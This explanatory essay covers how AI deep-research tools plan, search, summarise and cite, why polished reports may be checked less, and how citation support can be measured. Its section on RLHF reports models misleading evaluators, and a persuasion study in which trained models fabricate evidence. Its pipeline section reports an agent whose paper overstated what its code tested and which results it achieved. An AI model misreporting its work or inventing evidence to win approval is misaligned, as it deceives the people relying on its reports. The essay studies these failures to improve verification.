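# Designing AI research tools that show their evidence, uncertainty and revisions

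## How an AI research tool turns a question into a report

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans a search, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations, with little human input. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or several large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with web search tools attached. The paper represents the process as r = A(q), where q is the query, A is the agent and r is the report. The agent's work includes dozens of searches, a great deal of reading, notes, drafts and sometimes a review.

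Four of the big consumer chatbots have a mode of this kind in late 2026. OpenAI (in ChatGPT) and Google (in Gemini) call theirs Deep Research; Anthropic (in Claude) and Perplexity call theirs Research. In October 2026 the presenter Mikah Sargent asked all four the same question, about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento house and the available rebates. According to TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026), the reports took four to seven minutes and cited 7 to 50 sources. Some jobs take longer. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, most tasks should finish within 20 minutes and typically cost one to three dollars. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced a slower, more thorough version alongside the standard one. Developers can also run open systems, such as Open Deep Research from the software company LangChain, and read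 the code.

AI research tools have a wide range of users. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists people in finance, science, policy and engineering as intended users, along with shoppers choosing a car or a sofa. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* breaks down actual use at the time of the Claude 4 models. Software development was the largest category at only 10%, followed by professional and technical writing (8%), business strategy (8%), academic research and teaching material (7%) and checking facts about people, places or organisations (5%).

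### An invented example

The following case is invented, studies included. Someone asks a research tool whether later school start times improve grades. The tool finds four sources:

- S1 is a trial in which pupils slept longer and got better grades.
- S2 is a larger study in which pupils slept longer and their grades did not change.
- S3 is a review that reports better grades, but its finding on grades rests on S1.
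- S4 is a news article about one school.

The tool then writes a report with three claims.

| Claim | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| C1: pupils sleep longer | S1 and S2 |
| C2: grades rise | S1 and S3 |
| C3: the effect holds in all schools | S4 |

Every claim has a citation, and C2 has as many as C1. Readers have to open the sources to discover that C2 depends on a single trial, that the larger study found no change in grades, and that C3 generalizes from one school to all schools. A tool can produce such a report even when no stage of its work obviously fails.

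### The stages

Companies disclose little about how their products work internally, as Chen and colleagues note about OpenAI and Perplexity. Most public knowledge of the stages comes from open systems and the companies' own engineering posts. Each stage passes material to the next. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) lists such material for a pipeline with several phases: research questions, code, experiment logs, analysis summaries, drafts and internal reviews.

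An AI research tool starts by planning its work. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planner in Open Deep Research writes a research brief, which a supervisor splits into subtasks for several researcher agents working in parallel. Claude's version is similar, but its lead agent also saves the plan to a separate memory, because the model can hold only 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and would lose the plan if the text exceeded that limit. The lead agent then gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and a boundary for its task. Anthropic's engineers began requiring this detail after they gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work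 on 2025 supply chains.

The plan therefore determines how the tool interprets the question. In the school example, it determines whether "grades" covers exam results or teachers' marks, and whether any subagent will look for studies that found nothing. ChatGPT users can edit a proposed plan before the search begins, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google's developer version skips that step unless the developer switches it on. The report generally omits the instructions given to individual subagents. Planning mistakes are common and hard to repair later. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, cite an analysis of multi-agent systems, not only research tools, in which 44.2% of failures came from faulty specifications, misread tasks and poor division of the work.

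The tool then searches in a loop. An agent sends a query, reads some of the results, looks for gaps and sends another query. Google estimates that a typical task takes about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens, some of them from text that is processed more than once. For the Max version, it estimates up to about 160 searches and 900,000 tokens. Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into its prompts to match effort to the question. A simple fact calls for one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research calls for more than ten subagents.

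Many tools also run code. OpenAI trained its agent to use a browser and the Python programming language so it can analyse data and draw charts. In Rasheed and colleagues' description of scientific agents, the model writes a program, runs it in an isolated environment, reads the error messages and tries again.

This stage leaves behind lists of search results, downloaded pages, programs and their output. The finished report shows the pages it cites and perhaps a chart. It normally omits the queries that returned nothing, the pages that the agent opened and dropped, and the reason the search ended. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent stops either because it judges the evidence sufficient or because it has used up its computing budget, and a reader of the report cannot tell which. It is just as hard to tell from the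 report how an agent chose its sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the company's research tool tended to choose web pages built to rank high in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs with better information, and the engineers added instructions to correct this.

Code can also differ from the plan. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from The AI Scientist, a system by the company Sakana AI that designs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The plan called for cross-validation with several values of k, the number of parts the data is split into so that each can be held back in turn for testing. After some rounds of revision, the program in effect tested only one value, but the paper still described the full set.

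The searchers read more than a writer model can comfortably take in, so the system condenses the material into notes. Anthropic's engineers call compression the essence of search. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, reader agents extract evidence from individual documents, and an aggregator merges the extracts into a "mini-report" for each subtask. Each extract carries an identifier computed from its page's web address, so the final bibliography can point back to that page. However, the identifier only shows which document the evidence came from, and that document may be fifty pages long. Cost also affects how the summarising is done. When Chen and colleagues tested Open Deep Research, they used a smaller, cheaper model for summarising than for the other tasks.

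The notes may be the most important thing the reader never sees, because the writer works largely from them. If the subagent that read S3 notes "review finds better grades" but leaves out that the finding came from S1, the writer has two sources for C2 that look independent. If the subagent that read S2 had a subtask about sleep and its note covers only sleep, the result on grades is left out before anyone has weighed it.

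Then a writer model turns the notes into prose. Some systems keep the source identifiers from the notes and turn them into a bibliography at the end. Claude's Research mode instead finishes the report first, then passes it and the documents to a separate "CitationAgent" that finds where citations belong. A citation added this way shows where a later model found a match for the sentence, which may not be where the sentence came from.

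The writer also sets how strongly the report states each finding, and this is the step where a finding about one school is most likely to become a claim about "all schools". In another of Rasheed and colleagues' cases, The AI Scientist ran an experiment meant to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computation. The manuscript presented the result as improved training efficiency and relied on the accuracy figures.

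Some systems add an automatic review, in which another model, or the same one with a different instruction, criticises the draft and checks whether the claims follow from the evidence. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, treats planning, retrieval, memory and answer generation as the key components, so a reviewer is better thought of as an extra. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewer is limited because it often works from the same evidence as the writer. It can detect that C3 overreaches, since the notes mention only one school, but it can hardly detect that S2 contradicts C2 if the notes leave out S2's result on grades. The review produces objections and a corrected draft, but the reader usually gets only the draft.

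### Claims, sources and the trail between them

A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can check on its own. A sentence often contains several claims. "Later starts give pupils more sleep and better grades" contains both C1 and C2, and S2 supports only the first half. Before grading a report, Chen and colleagues have a language model break it into "atomic" claims and attach to each claim any web addresses cited for it. A source is whatever the claim cites, such as a paper, a dataset or a web page. The source supports the claim when its content gives good reason to accept the claim.

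Provenance is a wider notion. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. For a report, that means where each piece of information came from and what the tool did to it. The evidence trail is the part of this record that leads from a claim back to the passages, data, code and inferences it rests on. The trail for C2 would run from the claim to S1 both directly and through S3, so readers could see that the two citations amount to one trial.

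A record of everything the agent did would not automatically contain this trail. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information (documents, notes, claims) and steps (searches, tool calls), and the links between them have types, such as "supports", "contradicts" or "caused". The evidence view keeps the links about support, contradiction and derivation and drops those about cause and procedure. Two quite different runs can share the same evidence view, so it cannot show how the agent worked. The full graph includes causes, but something that influenced the agent does not necessarily support what it did. For example, a false item in the agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

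Rasheed and colleagues observe that an ordinary activity log of queries, retrieved papers and executed code lacks the reasoning that turned evidence into conclusions. Running the agent again does not recover that reasoning, since the model may choose differently the second time.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a reader's attitude towards a tool, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the reader does with the output, such as accepting, editing or discarding it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and stress that trust and reliance can differ. For example, a head teacher who has little trust in the tool but has a meeting in ten minutes may still paste C2 into a slide. If C2 is wrong, this is also overreliance, which means accepting incorrect output. Underreliance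 means rejecting correct output.

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review in the journal *Human Factors*, argued that trust guides reliance when a system is so complex that understanding it fully is impractical. A tool that runs 80 searches for one answer is surely that complex. Designers should want people to tell correct output from incorrect output and act on the difference. High acceptance does not show that people are doing this, because someone who accepts every sentence from a tool that is nearly always right will do well on average without checking any of them.

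Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about policy analysts or working scientists. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations also have a gap, because they preserve what users type next but mostly not what users believe or later decide.

### The report alone, or also what it was made from

A research tool can show the reader only the report, or also the material behind it. The argument for showing only the report is that people use these tools to save time. OpenAI promised to do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours, and a user who has to read through 80 lists of search results saves little time. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays the research process, but also warns that showing all the information directly would overwhelm people.

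Their interviews with eight frequent users also identified shortcomings. Commercial tools showed some of the process, but the displays were "simplified and incomplete", and one participant called it very cumbersome to find the source behind a conclusion and then the relevant passage within it. *Atlas* (2026) reports that researchers who hand long projects to agents similarly struggle to reconstruct which directions the agent pursued or abandoned and what it assumed. One of them built a table by hand, with brain areas as rows, phases of the task as columns and a verdict on a hypothesis in each cell, because the agent's output offered no such overview. Rasheed and colleagues argue that once a report takes minutes to generate, most of the effort goes into checking which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the evidence conflicts.

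The two sides disagree about what to select from the raw log and how to present it. Few readers want the log itself, and it would not contain the evidence trail anyway. A fuller answer to the school question could show next to C2 that S3 depends on S1 and that S2, the larger study, found no change in grades. It could also give the tool's confidence in C2, though OpenAI admitted at launch that its agent often failed to convey confidence accurately. If the tool had found S2 only after delivering a first version, the answer could keep the old wording of C2 beside the new one, with the reason for the change.

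## Why a finished-looking answer may be checked less

A polished answer is fluent, well organised and looks complete, whatever the quality of its content. The argument against polished AI answers is that readers check them less, so more errors get through. Readers treat easy reading as a sign of truth, which made some sense when good prose took skill and effort, but a language model can produce it easily. Training on human ratings may then favour answers that look right over answers that are right. The finished text also lacks the hesitations, gaps and rejected options that would show a checker where to look.

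Experiments and market data support the early steps fairly well, at least in settings close to the ones the researchers studied, but the conclusion about errors rests mostly on inference.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists call the ease with which information seems to be taken in processing fluency. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and two colleagues asked students to rate plausible statements in several sessions, weeks apart. The students found repeated statements more credible, including the false ones. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and so does legible type. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour stood out from the background.

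*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to prose style. It uses the term "Fluency Trap" for readers' continued trust in fluent text even though machines can now produce it with little effort. The extension is plausible, but a well-written paragraph differs from a repeated sentence or a bright colour, so the earlier findings may not apply. In the paper's own experiment, participants who saw no indicator of evidence could not tell accurate summaries from fabricated ones, but fluency may or may not have been the cause.

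Relying on this cue can also be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that ease is a useful guide when it correlates with what a person wants to know. For example, the names of large cities come to mind more easily than the names of small ones, so someone guessing which of two cities is larger can do quite well by choosing the more familiar name. Similarly, trusting well-written text works as long as good writers also tend to be well informed.

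An experiment with AI answers comes closer to the case of research tools. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. In the part that varied explanation length, 179 people each saw 40 questions. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

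Longer explanations made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect.

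These participants had little else to go on. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and the researchers told those who answered trivia questions not to look anything up. The models are also old now. Processing fluency in the strict sense can hardly explain the result, because 115 words take more work to read than nine. Apparent thoroughness, which is also part of polish, seems a better explanation. The experiments establish that ease makes short statements more believable and that length makes explanations more convincing. Extending these findings to a polished report of several pages, read by someone who could open its sources, is an inference.

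### What polish used to cost

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains how people can learn something from a feature that has little value in itself. Suppose employers cannot observe ability, but able workers can produce some visible sign of it more easily than others. If the sign takes enough effort, only the able workers will find it worth producing, and employers can use it to identify them. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If the sign becomes almost effortless to produce, everybody produces it and employers can no longer use it to tell who is able.

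Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written job applications before and after the release of ChatGPT on Freelancer.com, a platform where people bid for short jobs. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored the applications on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job post, and four concerned general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone.

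Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on an application helped a worker as much with employers as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. The score predicted how long the worker had spent on the application, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for a high score fell sharply, and the score no longer predicted successful completion. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, higher scores were associated with less effort.

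Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The study is strong evidence that writing can stop being a useful signal when it takes little effort to produce. It is less direct evidence about polish, because much of the score measured how well the writing was tailored to the job post. Tailoring reveals more about a worker than good grammar does, because it shows that the worker has read and understood the post.

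It also poses a problem for the argument against polish, because the employers adjusted. They stopped paying extra for well-written applications once those applications stopped predicting good work, whereas people misled by fluent writing would have kept paying extra. Employers may have adjusted because they compare many applications side by side. The average job attracted 29 applications in the earlier period and 63 in the later one, so an employer could easily notice that they all looked tailored. Someone who asks a research tool one question sees one report and may never find out whether it was right. Such readers may learn more slowly, but data on freelancers cannot show whether they do.

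### Training on human preference

Developers commonly refine chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour qualities other than correctness, the chatbot can learn to produce those qualities.

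Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four AI search engines in early 2023 for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and found an early hint that raters might check finished-looking answers less. Raters gave Bing Chat the lowest mark for usefulness, 4.34 out of 5, although 89.5% of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. YouChat got the highest mark, 4.62, although only 63.6% of its citations did. Across the four systems, the correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96.

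A correlation over four data points is weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues offer a fairly innocent explanation for the pattern. Systems that copied closely from their sources had accurate citations but often failed to answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The sources supported those statements, but a rater had good reason to find them unhelpful.

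Later, larger studies of preference disagree. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers from AI search systems. Voters tended to favour longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Preference was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as with supporting ones (0.285).

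In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. These judges preferred fewer citations, spread over a wider range of sources, and had no clear preference for length. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Both studies are correlational and their users and questions differ, so expertise and access to sources are only two of the possible reasons for their different results. Hou and colleagues also tested four language models as judges, and at least two of them strongly favoured longer answers. Developers often use such models in place of expert raters, so training can reward longer answers even if experts do not prefer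 them.

The best-known experiment on the training itself is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results under time pressure. On the story questions, with a reward model based on general user votes, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. When the model got a question wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. They reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

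In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious flaws. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model was not given the stories. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue well but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

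Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The choice of model also mattered, since the newer one did not learn to exploit the reward even when they restored the cuts. Their critique removes much of the support for the original figures, but the general risk remains, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The flawed setup is still informative, because a reward model given an argument without the story is in much the same position as a rater who reads a cited report without opening the sources.

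Other experiments also show approval and misleading language rising together. For example, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a marketplace test set, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested a more extreme incentive by training small models to play the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and any factual claim not based on it counted as a fabrication. Another language model played a juror, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. When the juror was strongly inclined to acquit at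 the start, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour them over fabrication. The trained models also became worse at recognising fabricated claims as false.

Research tools are usually meant to inform people, and developers do not normally reward them for changing people's minds. The juror was also a model, and the same model identified the fabrications, so the study provides little evidence of how people would have reacted. It does show how easily rewarding persuasion can produce false evidence. Wei and colleagues got a better balance when they combined penalties for misleading strategies with instructions and examples of honest persuasion, so developers can do something to correct the incentive. It is unknown how strongly ordinary training pushes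 today's commercial research tools toward misleading persuasion.

### What the finished text leaves out

A colleague's rough draft often contains clues for a checker, such as a question mark in the margin, an empty cell in a table or a note that another explanation did not work out. The finished report from a research tool usually has none of these. It also omits failed searches, discarded pages and the reason the search ended.

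Steyvers and colleagues compared participants' estimates of whether a model's answers were correct with the probabilities the model internally assigned to those answers, which chatbot users do not normally see. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with AUC values between 0.746 and 0.781. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.589 to 0.602. The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it did not reach the reader.

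In the same study, explanations that opened with "I am not sure" considerably lowered participants' confidence. The researchers had prompted the models to write this regardless of the models' actual confidence, so hesitant wording can mislead people as much as confident wording does. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

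Training may also remove the mistakes that people know how to spot. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming test reported that the trained model made fewer of the common errors they usually looked for, even in programs that were wrong. This finding is tentative because of flaws in the training, in which the software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that confident, fluent output leads users to confuse "stylistic polish with epistemic reliability". It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and does not test the claim itself. There is reasonably good evidence that finished answers lose information about uncertainty. It is still an inference that readers would make good use of the gaps and rejected options if they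 saw them, and a long record of abandoned ideas could just as well distract them.

### Whether more errors get through

If a share *e* of a report's claims is wrong and the reader catches a share *d* of those errors, then a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all the claims is wrong and goes unnoticed. The argument against polish is that it lowers *d*. A good test would plant errors in a text, randomly assign readers to a polished or rough version of it, and count how many errors each group missed. The studies below test this less directly.

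*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined what users do when the company's chatbot, Claude, produces an "artifact", meaning a finished document, piece of code, interactive tool or similar product. It analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges, and used a language model to record whether each contained any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. About 12% of the conversations involved an artifact.

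| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| User clarifies the goal | +14.7 |
| User specifies a format | +14.5 |
| User refines the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| User identifies missing context | −5.2 |
| User checks facts | −3.7 |
| User questions the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

In artifact conversations, users gave more direction and refined the work more, but they did less visible evaluation and questioned Claude's reasoning less. This is somewhat surprising, because across the whole sample, conversations in which users refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning.

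Anthropic's researchers suggest that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. They also give two other explanations. People may ask for artifacts when factual precision matters less, as in interface design. Or they may evaluate the product in ways that would not appear in the conversation, such as running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

The data don't show which explanation is right, because users chose their own tasks. People who want a web page differ from people who want a legal question answered, and so do the tasks. Either difference could produce the pattern even if polish had no effect. The study also compared conversations with and without artifacts, which is an imperfect measure of polish because some artifacts are rough and some chat answers are very polished. Finally, the researchers counted visible acts of checking, not errors. If users found the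 same mistakes by running the code, *d* would not have fallen.

Experiments avoid the problem of self-chosen tasks. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. They learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or a web search, and in some of the experiments they then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web, even when the core facts were the same. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the summary users also wrote less informative advice, felt less invested in it and were less likely to follow it themselves.

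One of the experiments used a version of ChatGPT that linked to the original sources. Only about a quarter of its roughly 800 participants clicked on any link, and the result was the same. Melumad says such tools appeal because people can "get a polished synthesis and move on". *More polished, not necessarily more learned* summarises an earlier experiment that found a similar pattern. People who researched online with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, while those who used a search engine seemed to go into more depth.

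These results are about learning, and a person may learn little even from an entirely correct summary. The experiments also compare a synthesis with a list of links, so they do not isolate the effect of polish. A clumsy summary would also save readers the work of finding and combining sources, and Melumad and Yun attribute deeper knowledge to that work. PsyPost notes that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with something at stake might open more links.

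Evidence from everyday use is scarce. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier research consists of controlled experiments and data from particular platforms, and that researchers know little about how language models change people's use of the open web. There is fairly good evidence that people who receive a synthesis do less of the work that might reveal an error. Polish may plausibly also cause them to miss more errors, but none of these studies tests this directly.

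### Clear writing and better tools

Good prose can also make an answer easier to check. Claim C2 in the school example, "Grades rise", is easy to test because it is definite. A vaguer claim, such as "later starts may have some academic benefits", would be harder to disprove and less useful. Wen and colleagues' programming test offers some support for this point. The trained model wrote less readable programs, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The setup may have encouraged dense code, since Chandna and colleagues found that it limited the length of the output. Even so, the test suggests that hard-to-follow output can get past a checker, just as smooth output can.

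A tidy layout can also help readers check an answer by making it easy to see when citations in the text do not match the reference list. Expert judges marked down answers with this mismatch in a smaller set of 169 comparisons that Hou and colleagues analysed. Designers therefore have little reason to make the writing worse. They could instead shorten explanations, since Steyvers and colleagues' participants judged no worse with nine words than with a full paragraph. They could also word weak claims more cautiously than strong ones.

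The other objection is that people should check less as tools improve. If a tool gets 10% of its claims wrong and a reader catches 60% of those errors, 4% of all claims are errors that get through. If a new version gets only 4% wrong, the reader can stop checking and let through no more errors than before. Checking less may therefore be a sensible response to experience. The later section on readers' behaviour covers the separate question of whether an additional check would be worth the time.

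Ibrahim and colleagues discuss a similar defence of calculators, which holds that losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that language models do not meet these conditions across the many tasks people give them. Models have improved since that paper appeared, so the same defence of relying on them has probably become stronger for simple factual questions. It is weaker for a long report that mixes easy and difficult claims.

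In the school example, two studies support the claim that pupils sleep longer, but the claim about all schools rests on a news article about one school. A reader who can check only one claim should check the second. The tool's average accuracy doesn't help the reader choose, and neither does the prose, because the same model writes both sentences equally well. Polish can also mislead a reader comparing versions of a report, since the citations may get worse while the presentation stays as good.

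## When a source supports a claim, and how often AI citations do

A citation raises four separate questions: does the source exist, is it about the subject of the claim, does it support the claim, and is it good evidence? In the school example, the news article S4 exists and deals with school start times, but what happened at one school does not support C3, a claim about all schools. The review S3 exists, is on topic and supports C2 by reporting better grades, but it adds little evidence because that finding comes from a trial the report already cites.

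Support also differs from truth. C3 may be true even though S4 does not support it, and S1's support for C2 does not guarantee that C2 is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses a language model to judge each claim's citation and factual accuracy separately. The model judges the citation using only the sources that the report cited for the claim, but it may use all the evidence supplied to judge accuracy. It can also answer "partial", for instance when a sentence about sleep and grades cites a study that measured only sleep.

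### Why similar text is not supporting text

Research tools often pick passages by text similarity. A model converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the search query in the same way. The tool then compares the query's vector *a* with each passage's vector *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

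The cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when they point in almost the same direction. The tool returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity.

Rasheed and colleagues give two reasons why a high cosine similarity does not show support. First, cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping *a* and *b* changes nothing, whereas support runs one way, from evidence such as a trial to the claim. Second, evidence can support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and a single measure of closeness does not separate these cases. A search for "later starts improve grades" would probably return both S1 and S2, because both are about start times and grades. Rasheed and colleagues mention a similar failure in ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

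They conclude that larger models cannot fix the problem. That is right about the similarity score, but a research tool can also use a language model to read S2 and detect that grades did not change. Some tools also add a second selection step. *SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for reports on how cities handle waste. The chatbot picks 40 passages by similarity, then a second model reads each one together with the question and keeps the best 12. The second model still scores relevance, so the model that writes the answer has to judge whether a passage supports the claim.

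### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources, leaving out sentences that need no citation. The school report has five citations, each linking a claim to a source. The source supports the claim in every citation except C3 with S4, so precision is 4/5, or 0.8. The cited sources support two of the three claims, so recall is 2/3, or about 0.67.

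Citation precision and recall can move in opposite directions. A tool that cites only its safest claims gets high precision but low recall. If it instead puts six sources after every sentence, it may get high recall but low precision, and the reader has to work out which of the six supports the sentence.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, calculate such measures from two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix *C* has a 1 where the statement cites the source. The support matrix *F* has a 1 where the source supports the statement, whether or not the report cites it there. Multiplying matching cells (⊙) and adding up gives the number of correct citations:

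- Citation accuracy = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*C*
- Citation thoroughness = Σ(*C* ⊙ *F*) / Σ*F*

Accuracy is the same as precision. Thoroughness resembles recall but measures the share of available supporting links that the report shows. If the school report's sources support nothing beyond the four correct pairs, its thoroughness is a perfect 1 even though C3 has no support, because C3's row in *F* is empty and does not affect the result. For this reason, DeepTRACE also reports the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, which here is one in three.

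### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Precision and recall do not show whether a report hides a conflict between its sources or how long a reader needs to check the report. In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, which covers both and relies on a graph that links sources to claims.

PROV, the W3C's provenance model, already provides some of the structure by linking documents and other entities to the activities and the people or programs that produced them. A PROV record could show that the writer model used S2 when it produced C2, but not that S2 counts against C2. Rasheed and colleagues point out that such a record explains how a system made something but not why a research claim is correct, because it lacks clear links between each claim and its evidence.

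Their own graph has nodes for sources, reasoning and claims. A source node contains an address, an excerpt and the retrieval time. A reasoning node contains an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made the inference. A claim node contains a statement and its location in the report. Each link has one of four types: supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite. A "supports" link also has a strength *v* between 0 and 1 that estimates how far the source's content implies the claim. Following the links backwards from a claim gives its provenance path.

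The standard defines four measures on this graph. In the formula for soundness, *v*(*c*, *s*) is how strongly source *s* supports claim *c*, and τ is a threshold that depends on the field.

| Measure | Formula | School report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path ÷ all claims | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Provenance soundness | Citation pairs with *v*(*c*, *s*) > τ ÷ all citation pairs | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
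| Contradiction transparency | Reported conflicts between sources ÷ all conflicts between sources | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
| Audit effort | Minutes an expert spends verifying a sample of claims ÷ number of claims in the sample | Requires a test with experts |

Two of these definitions can be read in more than one way. C3 links to S4, so coverage is 0.67 if every link in a complete path must hold, and 1 if any link will do. The paper's worked example leaves this unclear, because it describes a soundness of 0.25 both as one valid citation pair in four and as one traceable claim in four, although the example has three claims. In the school report, S1 and S2 conflict on grades. The formula counts pairs of sources, so S2 and S3 could count as a second conflict, but the report mentions neither conflict, so the result is zero either way.

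In this example, soundness equals precision and coverage equals recall, so the standard's main additions are the measures of conflict and effort. A report could have perfect precision and recall while leaving out every study that contradicts it. If the tool had retrieved those studies, a transparency score of zero would show the omission.

The graph is less helpful for judging the quality of evidence. By definition, a source node has no incoming links, so the graph cannot directly record that S3 depends on S1. A designer would have to record that dependence in a reasoning node. S3 also counts as much toward soundness as a second trial would.

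Measuring audit effort requires people, so Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute. This is crude, since a hundred-page report counts as one source but may take longer to search than three short abstracts. They also say that an agent is auditable only if verifying its claims takes much less effort than generating them. If effort means time, that is a very strict test for a tool that writes a report in six minutes.

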